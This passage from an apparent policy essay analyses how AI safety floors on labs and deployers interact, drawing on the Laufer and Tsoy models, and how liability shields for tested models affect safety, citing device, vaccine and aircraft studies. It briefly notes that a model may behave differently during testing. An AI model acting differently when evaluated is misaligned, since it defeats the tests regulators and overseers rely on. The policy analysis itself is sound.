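The worked example in the paper's first version uses the same floor of 0.49, but the firms bargain over the revenue split after they learn the rule and choose the split that maximises their joint payoff. The lab gets almost 88% of the revenue. Its effort falls only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.245, and its payoff nearly doubles to 0.37, while the deployer earns nothing. Bargaining therefore protects the lab's effort in this case, but the rule still backfires, as final safety drops to 0.49.

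### How general the backfiring result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that if each firm gets part of the revenue, every game of this simple kind has some weak deployer floor that backfires, where "weak" means at or below the safety level the firms would reach anyway. The range of harmful floors narrows as the deployer's share of the revenue grows. If the lab got only a fifth of it, a floor would have to exceed 0.45 to backfire.

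Customers may pay for performance as well as safety. The paper's first version explored that case mainly through simulations. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues prove the result for all cases with such costs in which both firms would invest in safety and performance without a rule. The proof applies if safety work makes performance cheaper, leaves its cost unchanged, or makes it somewhat more expensive, but not if it makes performance much more expensive. They also solved the model for 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue splits and looked at three ways of bargaining over the split, and some floors backfired under all three. Backfiring never occurs when the floor binds only the lab.

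Performance can allow the lab to avoid safety work at higher deployer floors. If performance earns as much as safety and costs the same, the deployer can support itself with its earnings from performance while doing all the safety work. In the equal-split example, the lab can then stay at zero safety effort up to a deployer floor of 0.75, instead of 0.5. In the first version's simulations, when only the deployer faced a floor, the lab put its effort into performance and left safety to the deployer.

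The result became news when the journal PNAS published it on 20 July 2026. Yildirim's (2026) headline, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, is broader than the finding, which concerns weak floors that fall mainly on deployers. In the published version, Laufer and colleagues warn that they show what can happen in a stylised game and do not measure any current regulation. The numbers here, such as the floor of 0.49, therefore help show the direction and cause of an effect but do not correspond to any actual law.

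### Why a pair of floors can benefit both firms

The last row of the table is more hopeful. When the lab must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875.

The two firms could not reach this outcome by a promise alone. If they agreed on the same levels without a law and the lab did its part, the deployer would earn 0.25 by keeping its word but 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. It would therefore stop there, leaving the lab with only 0.125. The lab expects this and goes back to investing 0.25. A law that binds both firms acts as a commitment device because it removes the temptation to break the agreement. Laufer and colleagues prove that a pair of floors, each slightly above what the firms would do anyway, makes both better off under any split that gives each of them something. They suggest that this may be why some firms call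 for regulation.

The benefit depends on the rule binding both firms. A floor of 0.4 on the lab alone raises final safety to 0.65, because the deployer still adds 0.25, but it lowers the lab's payoff and raises the deployer's. The lab would lose money and withdraw if its floor were above about 0.68, so in this example a rule on the lab alone can't raise final safety beyond about 0.93. A rule on the deployer alone can raise final safety to 1, but the lab then does just enough to keep the deployer from leaving, and the deployer earns nothing.

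### One lab that sells to competing deployers

Tsoy models a lab that serves several rival firms, such as the travel agencies with chatbots. In the main model, the agencies bear all the losses when a chatbot misbehaves, so the lab gains from safety only what the agencies will pay for it. The lab first invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then does its own safety training and competes for customers.

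The model measures safety work in training examples. The lab supplies n examples, including a baseline of 1 for the safety the AI model has before any extra training, and each agency adds k of its own. An agency's total safety is k + n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the lab's general examples fit the agency's task less well than the agency's own. Apart from a part that no training can remove, an agency's loss from accidents is bA/(k + n^ρ)^β, where b measures how strongly accident costs depend on safety and A measures how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise.

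Tsoy's Proposition 5.1 gives each agency's best response. With λ as the cost of one of its own examples,

k = max(0, K − n^ρ), where K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

So each agency aims for a total of K and supplies only what the lab does not. When the lab does more, the agencies cut back by the same amount until they do nothing.

Theorem 5.2 gives the lab's choice. Let m be the number of agencies, φ the lab's bargaining power and μ the cost of one of the lab's examples. If the agencies pay a subscription that covers the cost of running the model plus a fixed fee,

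n = max(1, min(N₁, N₂))

N₁ = (mφρλ/μ)^(1/(1−ρ))

N₂ = (mφρβbA/μ)^(1/(1+ρβ))

N₁ applies while the agencies still do some safety work. The lab's training then saves them training costs, and the lab captures part of the saving through its fees. N₂ applies when the agencies do none, so more work by the lab directly reduces accidents. Total safety is the largest of K, N₂^ρ and 1.

This example assumes ten agencies, equal bargaining power (φ = ½), unit costs λ and μ of 1, ρ = ½, β = 1 and bA = 100. Each agency wants a total of 10. The lab's n is 6.25, which contributes √6.25 = 2.5 to that total, and each agency adds the remaining 7.5.

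| Situation | Lab's n | Lab's contribution, √n | Each agency's own work | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Audit requires n = 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Audit requires n = 144 | 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Agencies must reach 12 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Agencies' losses halved (bA = 50) | 6.25 | 2.5 | 4.57 | 7.07 |
| Agencies' losses cut by 96% (bA = 4) | 4.64 | 2.15 | 0 | 2.15 |
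| The same, but agencies must reach 3 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Proposition 6.2 covers an official audit of the lab, which raises n to the floor if the lab would otherwise choose less and leaves the agencies' rule unchanged. A floor of 25 therefore quadruples the lab's n without making any chatbot safer. Total safety rises only when the floor exceeds 100, sixteen times the n the lab would choose voluntarily. At a floor of 144, the agencies have stopped their own work and total safety is 12.

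The floor of 25 still lowers the industry's total cost of reaching the same safety. The lab spends 18.75 more, but the ten agencies together save 25 in training. In this example, 25 is the level that minimises the combined cost. The lab doesn't choose it voluntarily because it would pay all of the extra cost and recover only half of the agencies' savings. The agencies would gain by paying the lab to do more, but they negotiate separately and only after the lab has invested, so they don't reach such a deal.

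Rivalry, by contrast, leads the agencies to do more for safety than would maximise their combined profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others. If their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, combined profit would be highest at a total of about 5, half the 10 they actually reach. Profit leaves out uncompensated harm to customers, so this comparison does not show that 10 is too safe.

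Proposition 6.1 covers a floor on the agencies' finished products. A floor at or below K, the level the agencies aim for anyway, changes nothing. If the floor is above K, the agencies make up whatever the lab does not supply to reach the floor. As the last two rows of the table show, the lab never does less than it would with no rule and sometimes does more, so Tsoy finds no backfiring.

### How the timing of the fee causes the disagreement

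Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simple cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargaining alone is enough to explain the difference.

In the shared-revenue model, the firms agree on the split before the lab invests, and the lab's income then depends only on final safety. The deployer pays for any safety work the lab leaves to it. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after the lab has invested, when an agency can see how much work remains. A lab that has done little gets a lower fee, so it bears part of the cost of the work it left undone.

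A variation on the two-firm example confirms this. There is still a single deployer and the costs are the same, but the firms negotiate a fixed fee after the lab has invested, dividing the gains equally. With no rule, the lab again invests 0.25. The deployer now keeps all the revenue from any safety it adds, so it brings the product to 0.75. Suppose a regulator then imposes a weak floor of 0.74 on the deployer. If the lab cut its investment to zero, the gains to be divided would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.19, and the lab's payoff would fall from 0.1875 to about 0.096. The lab therefore still invests 0.25, and the floor no longer backfires, even without competition or a change in the cost function.

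The models also differ in how deployers respond when the lab does more, because they differ in how the value of additional safety changes. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each unit of safety is worth the same to customers however safe the product already is, so the deployer keeps adding 0.25. In Tsoy's, each extra example prevents fewer accidents than the last, so an agency stops at its target and treats the lab's work as a replacement for its own. A lab floor of 0.4 therefore raises final safety in Laufer and colleagues' model, while a floor of n = 25 has no effect on it in Tsoy's.

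The lab's work in Tsoy's model serves every agency at once, so its reward also grows with the number of agencies. With four or fewer agencies in the example, the lab would add nothing to the baseline. The lab's n also depends on how the agencies pay. If they paid a negotiated price per token (a small unit of text that a model processes) and their services were halfway to identical, n would be about 4.1 instead of 6.25.

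Labs usually set a model's price after training it, which is closer to Tsoy's order of events. A long-term partnership with a revenue share agreed in advance is closer to the order in Laufer and colleagues' model. A drafter worried about backfiring should therefore look at the contracts in the relevant market. Even when a small agency accepts a published price without negotiating, the lab has a reason to build safety into a model if buyers in general will pay more for a safer one.

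### Both models assume that everyone can see how safe a model is

Neither model accounts for testing mistakes. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with a well-designed audit and fines large enough that no firm cheats. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a firm can meet the floor or leave the market, but it can't pretend to have met the floor. Real labs can also do the work a test measures and skip safety work that it misses.

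The firms can also see each other's efforts. This matters especially for Tsoy's result, because the lab earns a higher fee only if the agencies can tell that its model is safer. If they couldn't, the fee would not depend on n and the lab would stop at the baseline of 1. The agencies would expect this and do 9 units of work each instead of 7.5. Total safety would stay at 10, but the lab would have given up alignment work. An official test that reports how safe each model is could restore the lab's reward, whereas one that reports only a pass would reward the lab only for reaching the floor.

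Tsoy's results do not cover catastrophic risk. The model also assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI gives them an advantage too modest for one agency to drive the others out of business, which is doubtful in industries that AI is changing quickly. Laufer and colleagues assume that a deployer can only add to the lab's safety work, though they acknowledge research in which further training for performance made a model less safe.

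Assuming a single lab is less of a problem than it looks. In a sketch of a market with several labs, Tsoy finds that competition lowers the fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, as long as switching is costly enough for the labs to keep some profit.

### Dropping a deployer's duty

Legislatures can change what deployers must do, what labs must do, and who bears the losses. In these models, dropping a deployer's duty means removing the minimum safety level for its finished product. Few actual duties set such a minimum. Colorado's abandoned yearly assessments, for instance, required deployers to examine their systems, not to reach a set level of safety. An examination affects the lab mainly through what the deployer learns and then demands, and neither model includes that effect.

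Where deployers face a real floor, the effect of removing it depends on its height. In the shared-revenue model, removing a floor of 0.49 raises the lab's effort from zero to 0.25, but final safety rises only from 0.49 to 0.5. Removing a floor of 0.7 also raises the lab's effort, from about 0.11 to 0.25, but final safety falls to 0.5. Relieving deployers can therefore lead the lab to do more safety work while making the product less safe. Removing a floor of 1 reduces both the lab's effort and final safety.

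Now suppose the lab already has a floor of 0.5 and the legislature removes only the deployer's floor of 1. The lab stays at 0.5, since the law still requires it, and final safety falls from 1 to 0.75. The deployer's payoff rises to 0.3125, while the lab's halves to 0.125. In this model, a regulated lab therefore has a reason to oppose removing its customers' safety floor.

In Tsoy's model, relieving deployers of a legal safety minimum never raises the lab's effort. It has no effect if the agencies would meet the standard anyway. If the law had required a total of 12, removing the requirement returns the total to 10 and leaves the lab's effort unchanged. The worrying case is when the agencies lose little from accidents. With bA = 4 and a legal minimum of 3, the agencies need safety work to comply, and the lab can profit by supplying some of it more cheaply, so it chooses n = 6.25. Without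 the minimum, n drops to 4.64 and the total falls from 3 to 2.15. A deployer's duty can therefore create demand for the lab's alignment work, and it matters most when deployers have little other reason to avoid accidents.

There may be a further loss that neither model includes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that each deployer's checking also helps the rest of the economy by producing precedents, tools and shared knowledge. Each deployer pays the full cost but receives little of that benefit, so deployers already check too little. If the best-equipped deployers stopped checking, others would lose the benefits they had been getting for free.

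### Adding a floor for the lab

In both models, a safety floor for the lab raises the lab's effort whenever the floor exceeds what the lab would do anyway. It is the most reliable of the three changes for getting more alignment work from labs. Whether it makes finished products safer depends on how deployers respond.

In the shared-revenue model, replacing a deployer floor with a lab floor can raise or lower final safety, depending on how high the deployer floor was. Replacing a deployer floor of 0.49 with a lab floor of 0.4 raises the lab's effort from 0 to 0.4 and final safety from 0.49 to 0.65. If the deployer floor was 1, the same lab floor still raises the lab's effort, from 0.29 to 0.4, but final safety falls from 1 to 0.65. No lab floor could bring final safety back to 1, because the lab would withdraw first. A legislature therefore has good reason to replace a weak deployer floor,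 but would do better to keep a strong one alongside the lab floor.

In Tsoy's model, deployers do less safety work when the lab does more, but this should happen only where both are working on the same problem. In an extension of the model, firms invest separately in several safety properties, and the results hold for each property. A minimum standard for the lab's protection against weapons misuse would not lead a hospital to stop checking whether its assistant recognises heart attacks, if the hospital understands what the official test covered. But the hospital might mistake a pass on that narrow test for general approval. It would then cut work that the lab has not replaced, and total safety would fall, which cannot happen in the model.

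The same reasoning suggests that a lab floor adds most where deployers do nothing. Catastrophic risk is the obvious case, since most of the harm would fall on people who are not customers, and deployers have little reason to pay for protection. If customers paid nothing for this kind of safety, neither firm in Laufer and colleagues' model would invest in it without a rule. The rule could not then backfire, as they note in their June 2025 revision, because there would be no voluntary effort to lose. A binding floor would raise safety by its full amount, but the lab would do no more than the floor required, so the level of safety would depend entirely on where the regulator set it. This inference rests on their model alone, because Tsoy's excludes such risks.

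A very high floor can drive the lab out of the market in either model. Without a rule, the lab in the travel agency example stays in business if the cost advantage of AI is worth at least about 19 to each agency before accident and training costs. With an audit floor of 144, the advantage must be worth at least about 37. A lab with very valuable products can stay in business under strict rules, but the same floor might close a smaller lab.

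### Removing a deployer's losses

A law can leave a deployer's duties unchanged and still protect it from paying when something goes wrong. For Tsoy's agencies, this is the most damaging of the three changes. Halving their losses from preventable accidents lowers the safety they aim for from 10 to 7.07, and they make the entire cut by doing less themselves. The lab's n stays at 6.25 because the agencies still do some training, and the lab's contribution still saves them the same training costs.

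The lab starts to cut back only when bA falls below 6.25, a drop of about 94% in the agencies' losses. By then the agencies do no safety work of their own, and the lab can charge them only for reducing accidents. At bA = 4, the lab's n is 4.64. If the losses disappear, so does the lab's reward, and n returns to the baseline of 1. Someone who studied only the lab after a moderate liability cut might therefore find no change and miss the fall in product safety.

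Laufer and colleagues do not model accident losses separately, but avoiding them can be treated as part of safety's market value. If removing those losses halved that value, the lab would immediately cut its effort from 0.25 to 0.125, and final safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The models therefore differ on how soon the lab would react, but products become less safe in each. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* similarly concludes, by a different argument, that deployers check less than they should when they bear only a fraction of the harm they cause. These results are all theoretical, and estimating the size of the effects requires field evidence on liability.

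Tsoy finds that safety investment stays the same if the law moves losses from the agencies to the lab without changing the total. The lab raises its fees to cover the claims, and each agency makes the same profit as before. This result assumes that the lab and each agency can also bargain over how much safety work the agency will do, so the lab can require it in the contract. If the law instead leaves the losses with injured customers, nobody in the supply chain has a reason to prevent them.

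New liability for the lab, on top of what the agencies already bear, encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages that work by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

A legislature might combine an official audit of the lab with partial protection for deployers that use an approved model. Suppose the audit requires n = 25 and the protection halves the agencies' losses. The lab then does four times as much safety work as before and passes its test, but each agency cuts its own work from 7.5 to 2.07, so total safety falls from 10 to 7.07. To keep the total at 10 while granting the protection, the regulator would have to set the lab's floor at 100, which would raise the lab's spending on safety from 5.25 to 99.

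## Deciding whether passing the regulator's test should limit liability

Once a law requires labs to pass an official test, both the labs and the deployers that buy tested models will probably ask for protection from lawsuits in return. Several AI bills already offer such protection. Supporters say that expert examiners weigh a model's risks against its benefits to everyone, whereas a jury sees one injured person and judges with hindsight. Opponents reply that if passing the test shields a lab from liability, the lab has no reason to make its models safer than the test requires.

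In Tsoy's model, halving the deployers' losses made products less safe even when an audit quadrupled the lab's safety work, but a model cannot show how large such effects are in practice. Medical devices, vaccines and small aircraft provide some evidence, because courts and legislatures have at various times protected their makers from lawsuits or removed that protection.

### When lawsuits prevent harm better than rules do

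Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out the standard economic comparison. Liability works better where companies know more than the regulator about their risks and how to reduce them, because the prospect of paying for harm makes them use that knowledge. It also tends to cost less to run, since courts act only after something has gone wrong. Regulation works better where a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or where it would probably escape a lawsuit, for instance because the harm is thinly spread or hard to trace.

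A frontier AI lab knows far more about its model than any regulator, which favours liability. But the lab could not pay for a catastrophe, and a customer misled by a chatbot may never discover the error, or may be unable to prove that the model, rather than the deployer's instructions, caused it. These problems favour regulation. Shavell's analysis supports using both liability and regulation in such cases.

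He also argued that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. If compliance were a complete defense, no company would do more than the rules required. But regulators write rules with imperfect knowledge of each company, so the rules do not fit every company. Liability gives companies a reason to do more when they pose more risk than the rules assume, or when they could take useful precautions that the rules do not mention.

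*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson, 1990) gives another reason to combine regulation with liability. Companies often cannot predict how much care a court will demand, so they may take too little. A minimum standard corrects this. If companies can still be sued, the best minimum is lower than it would be under regulation alone. A legislature should therefore set a harder test if it bars lawsuits against labs that pass than if it allows them.

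### What a safety programme is worth to the lab

Suppose a lab spends x dollars a year on safety, which leaves a yearly chance p(x) of an accident that does harm h. If a court would make the lab pay with probability q, and the lab has assets A, its expected cost for the year is

x + q · p(x) · min(h, A)

The cost to society is x + p(x) · h, the lab's safety spending plus the expected harm. A lab that counts only its own costs stops spending on safety when another dollar would cut the damages it expects to pay by less than a dollar. It therefore spends too little if it might escape paying (q below 1) or could not pay for all the harm (A below h).

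A programme that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5% saves society $50 million a year on average. It is worth the same $50 million to a lab that is certain to pay for the harm, but only $10 million if courts would hold the lab liable one time in five. If passing the regulator's test is a complete defence, and the lab can pass without the programme, the programme is worth nothing to the lab. The lab would therefore fund a programme costing $8 million a year in the first two cases but not in the third.

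A complete defence is still a strong incentive to pass. Without the programme, a lab that is certain to pay faces expected damages of $100 million a year, so it would spend up to that amount on a defence that removes them. If the test required the programme, the lab would have more reason to adopt it than under ordinary liability. But this extra incentive matters only where passing is voluntary. A lab that must pass before it can sell anything will do so with or without the defence, so the defence mainly removes its reason to do more than the test requires.

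Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examined companies whose assets are too small to cover the harm they cause. A lab with only $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion, so the programme saves it only $10 million a year, even if it is certain to be sued successfully after an accident. Another programme might halve the size of the harm, from $10 billion to $5 billion, without changing the chance of an accident. Society would again save $50 million a year, but this lab would save nothing, because an accident of either size would bankrupt it. Liability therefore gives companies that cannot pay in full especially little reason to limit the scale of a disaster.

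The legal standard also affects the level of wealth at which this problem begins. Under strict liability, the $2 billion lab pays for an accident however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless, so adopting the programme frees it from liability and saves it $20 million a year, compared with $10 million under strict liability. Shavell found that, for this reason, negligence rules keep companies careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. This advantage depends on courts recognising which precautions a careful lab would have taken, and even specialists disagree about that in alignment work.

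### Vaccines: no visible loss of safety

*The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) makes the most direct argument for protecting companies that pass an official test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and many medical devices may be sold. Liability is useful because buyers don't know exactly how safe each product is. If they did, lawsuits would not change safety. Expected damages would raise the maker's cost per unit, but they would raise what buyers were willing to pay by the same amount, since buyers would expect to receive the damages if something went wrong.

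An official test addresses the same weakness by setting a minimum safety standard and showing buyers that the product meets it. If that standard is already stricter than the one producers would meet under the threat of lawsuits, liability adds no safety. It works like a tax, raising the price and keeping some people from a product that would help them. Philipson and colleagues limit this argument to conduct that the regulator oversees, and they would still allow lawsuits for fraud.

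Philipson and colleagues tested the idea on a US vaccine programme. Before it began, lawsuits against manufacturers had multiplied and prices had risen quickly. An earlier study they cite attributed up to 90% of the price of one childhood vaccine to liability. The programme shielded manufacturers from most claims and compensated injured people from a tax on vaccines. Prices fell afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence that vaccines became less safe.

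This result supports immunity under the demanding conditions that apply to vaccines. Manufacturers must test vaccines on large numbers of people, under the FDA's supervision, before approval, and the programme continued to compensate the injured. Serious vaccine injuries are also rare, so a small decline in safety would be hard to detect. Regulators cannot learn as much about a model's alignment from any current test as they can about a vaccine from a large clinical trial, partly because a model may behave differently during testing.

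### Medical devices that lost their test and their legal shield

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. As the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains, Class III includes replacement heart valves and other devices that sustain life, and generally requires premarket approval supported by clinical evidence. For Class II, the maker usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need no review before sale.

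*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies types of medical devices that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class. The moves from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998 are the most relevant to liability. In the 1990s, courts often dismissed injury claims against Class II devices because the FDA had cleared them, but makers of Class I devices had no such protection. Products such as ventilator tubing therefore lost FDA review and this protection from lawsuits at the same time.

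Rogers compared reports of serious harm before and after each move with reports for similar devices that stayed in their class. After the move to Class I, yearly hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than the comparison implied they would have been without it, and deaths were perhaps 40–70% lower. Device types became roughly twice as likely to produce at least one patent emphasising safety in a given year. Recalls fell by about half relative to comparison devices, but only from about seven years after the move.

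These figures combine the effects of less testing and more liability, but two comparisons suggest that liability explains the improvement. First, among publicly traded firms, those in the top third by assets became more than 150% more likely to produce a safety innovation, while smaller firms responded less. This fits the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm that would go bankrupt anyway has less to gain from preventing the worst accidents. Second, the FDA moved more than 200 other device types to Class I in 2015, and safety did not measurably change. Most of those device types had already been open to lawsuits.

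The moves from Class III to Class II fit the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. They eased testing requirements but left protection from liability largely in place. Hospitalisations rose in Rogers's preferred comparison, but the increase was not statistically significant in the others.

The evidence has serious weaknesses. Before the moves to Class I, the affected device types averaged only 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, yet the preferred estimate is a fall of 1.77. Reports cannot drop below zero, so most of the estimated fall must come from a rise in reports about the comparison devices. Manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, the year of the first moves, and Rogers accepts that this probably enlarged the early difference. Reports from hospitals and other sources also show a decline, so the change in reporting probably does not explain the whole estimated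 fall.

The effect of the legal change is also harder to isolate than it looks. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court weakened the liability shield for Class II devices in general, so some comparison devices lost protection at the same time, and devices that moved in 1998 had less protection left to lose. The results may also not apply to riskier devices, because the FDA chose device types with relatively good safety records.

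The estimates have also changed between drafts. Rogers (2023), an earlier version of the paper, put the fall in hospitalisations at 93–97%. The direction has stayed the same, but a drafter should not rely on any particular percentage.

Rogers explains that a device maker shielded from lawsuits does only what the regulator requires, because only an expert regulator can see any extra effort. If the requirement is low, making the firm liable can lead it to do more than the regulator requires. By the same reasoning, if a legislature introduced an easy test for AI and shielded every lab that passed, labs might do less for safety than they did when they were liable.

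### What happened after *Riegel*

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery. The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced, or preempted, his state claims because the FDA had given the device premarket approval. The decision settled that makers of fully approved devices are immune from most state injury claims about the features the FDA reviewed, typically the design. Makers of devices cleared through the easier Class II route do not have this immunity.

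Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, compared approvals before and after the decision. Approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to those in low-risk ones, which suggests that manufacturers moved towards risks they could no longer be sued for. More approvals may mean more useful devices, more dangerous ones or both, so this does not show whether patients were better off.

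Physicians also changed how they used devices, which Gentry and McMichael consider consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to physicians. If an injured patient cannot sue the manufacturer, the doctor or hospital becomes the obvious defendant. A shield for labs could similarly increase claims against deployers and give them more reason to check a model. If the same law protected deployers, that pressure would disappear and patients would bear the loss.

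Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After *Riegel*, lawsuits against fully approved devices declined relative to suits against high-risk devices that the ruling did not protect, so the decision reduced the companies' exposure. Some exposure remained because lawyers turned to claims that preemption might not cover, such as manufacturing defects.

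The study also found that companies facing a large lawsuit were about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the affected category while the suit was active, typically for about seven years. Rivals selling the same type of device also slowed down, by about half as much. New product submissions recovered after the litigation ended, and the companies did not slow down in other categories or file fewer patents.

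Devices introduced during the litigation later drew fewer reports of injury and death, and those introduced afterwards drew fewer still. The companies also devoted more of their patents to safety while the suits lasted. Galasso and Luo caution that they do not know how often doctors used each device, so fewer reports could mean safer devices or less use. Doctors may also have avoided using litigated types of device on the sickest patients. The patent results do not depend on usage, and they are also consistent with devices becoming safer.

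Liability can also delay improvements. Lawyers advise device companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because a plaintiff may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. A lab could have the same worry about retraining a model after an accident. A legislature can reduce this problem without granting immunity if it bars courts from treating a later fix as an admission of fault.

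An earlier paper by the same two economists concerns doctors, who are closer to the position of deployers because they use medical devices but do not make them. The economists found that when US states reduced doctors' liability, medical device patenting declined significantly compared with other states. Doctors probably became less willing to pay for technology that protected them from claims. This is field evidence for the mechanism in Tsoy's model, in which deployers pay for safety because they bear the losses. However, the finding covers medical device patents of all kinds and does not show that devices became less safe.

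### Old aircraft and their pilots

In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when aircraft passed this age limit.

The manufacturers could not have caused this improvement by designing better aircraft, since these aircraft had been flying for years. The improvement therefore reflects the behaviour of owners and pilots, who had more reason to maintain their aircraft and fly carefully once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

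Some AI deployers might respond in the same way if they could no longer pass claims back to the lab. But a careless pilot may die in the crash, whereas a careless travel agency harms its customers, so it will take more care only if it must pay for the harm or fears for its reputation. The study also doesn't examine how manufacturers would design new aircraft if they knew from the start that nobody could sue them, which is the position of a lab training its next model.

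### Why the findings differ

Limiting liability did no visible harm for vaccines, but restoring it seems to have improved safety for devices. The most likely reason for the difference is the quality of the official test. Vaccine trials measure safety directly. The Class II device review mainly checks whether a device resembles an older one, which the US Institute of Medicine considered insufficient to assure safety. Lawsuits do less to improve safety where the official test already catches most faults.

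The studies also capture different people's responses. Vaccine and device makers could still change their products, but the makers of old aircraft could not. The aircraft result shows that users may take more care when they can no longer sue the maker, while the device results suggest that makers may take more care once they can be sued. Both effects can occur with the same product, so the net effect of shielding a lab depends on whether the lab or the deployer can do more to prevent the harm. The lab can do more when the harm comes from a flaw in the model's training.

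The age of the product may also matter. Rogers estimates that after the move to Class I, serious harm fell as a share of reported problems only for device types more than about 63 years old. For moves from Class III to Class II, the threshold was about 30 years. By then, makers and regulators had learned how the devices tend to fail. Frontier models are only a few years old and change with each release, so lawsuits are a poor replacement for testing them. But a test for such a new product will also miss faults, which is a reason not to end the lab's responsibility when a model passes.

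None of these studies examined a change that adds an official test, excuses deployers from their own checks and limits liability all at once, as an AI law might. They are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Immunity is least risky when the test is demanding and measures the harm itself.

### Labs can pay for ordinary errors but not for a catastrophe

For everyday harm, the largest labs resemble the large device companies in Rogers's study. A lab with billions of dollars in revenue can pay thousands of patients harmed by its model, so liability should influence it, provided that injured people can find out what happened and prove it.

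A law that keeps AI incident reports confidential could weaken liability almost as effectively as an immunity clause. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of certain medical devices report adverse events in summaries that it did not publish, and it received 5.8 million reports this way. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made a lawsuit more likely but unpublished ones did not.

Liability works less well for catastrophes because a lab could pay for only a fraction of the damage. Suppose an accident would cost $2 trillion and a lab could pay $200 billion. A safety programme that cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1% is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $200 million to the lab, even if the lab is certain to be held liable. Liability therefore gives the lab a tenth of the right incentive to prevent the accident, and no incentive to reduce the damage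 from $2 trillion to $1 trillion, so protection against catastrophes has to come mostly from official testing.

Immunity for catastrophes could still do harm. A lab that can cut its expected damages by $200 million a year has a reason to fund a large alignment team, and immunity would remove that reason. But relative to the harm, immunity weakens the incentive for safety more for ordinary accidents that the lab can pay for in full.

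The FRONTIER Act's verification scheme covers only catastrophic risks. If a later law borrowed that scheme and gave labs that passed the assessment immunity from all injury claims, it would remove liability where liability works best, based on a test that didn't cover the harms involved. The patient whose heart attack the triage assistant missed, for instance, could not sue the lab.

Smaller labs are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they owe) for a wider range of harm. A large lab might also try to become judgment-proof by placing a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. Rogers looked for this among 20 new makers of spinal implants after the FDA eased the rules for those devices, and found only one subsidiary. This is only mildly reassuring, because spinal implants do not expose a company to damages on the scale of an AI catastrophe. Legislatures can require small labs to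 carry insurance, as Rogers suggests for device makers, or make parent companies liable for harm their subsidiaries cause.

### The legal options

The table applies the earlier example to a lab that would otherwise have to pay one time in five. It assumes the lab could pass the test without the safety programme. The chances of liability in the second and third rows are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI.

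| What passing the test does | Chance that the lab pays | Yearly value of the programme to the lab | What an injured person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 5 | $10 million | Sue as before |
| Counts as evidence of reasonable care | 1 in 10 | $5 million | Sue, and argue that the test missed the fault |
| Creates a presumption that the lab is not liable | 1 in 20 | $2.5 million | Sue, but must first overturn the presumption |
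| Gives a complete compliance defence | None | Nothing | Sue the deployer, if it was at fault |
| Preempts claims about the features tested | None for those features; 1 in 5 for others | Nothing, or $10 million if it concerns an untested feature | Sue the lab over untested features, or the deployer |

**Preemption** is the hardest option to reverse, because states cannot restore claims that federal law has displaced. Congress can also preempt claims without clearly deciding to. The 1976 device law barred states from imposing safety "requirements" that differed from the federal ones, and in *Riegel* the Supreme Court read that word to include the duties state courts enforce through injury claims. Congress had written no such clause for drugs, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a claim over an FDA-approved warning label proceed. A legislature that wants to stop states from writing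 their own AI tests but still let injured people sue should say so explicitly.

The law also needs to address labs that deceive the regulator. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that federal law bars state claims based on a company's fraud against the FDA. An AI law with a similar effect would leave it to the regulator to punish a lab that hid a dangerous test result.

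**A complete compliance defence** blocks a liability claim, as preemption does, but the lab must prove that it met the requirement, and the legislature can attach conditions. Michigan gave makers of FDA-approved drugs a nearly complete defence in 1995 and repealed it in 2023. The defence is suitable when a test measures the relevant harm directly and is updated as knowledge improves. Alignment tests are a poor fit because passing one is still weak evidence that a model is aligned.

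**Treating compliance as evidence** is closest to the usual American rule. Philipson and colleagues report that courts have generally treated FDA drug requirements as a minimum. A manufacturer that breaks them is extremely vulnerable in court, but one that obeys them can still lose. For AI, this approach would let a lab tell the jury what the examiners tested and found, and let the injured person point to what the examiners missed. A thorough assessment would help the lab more than a superficial one, so the lab would have some reason to submit to the harder test.

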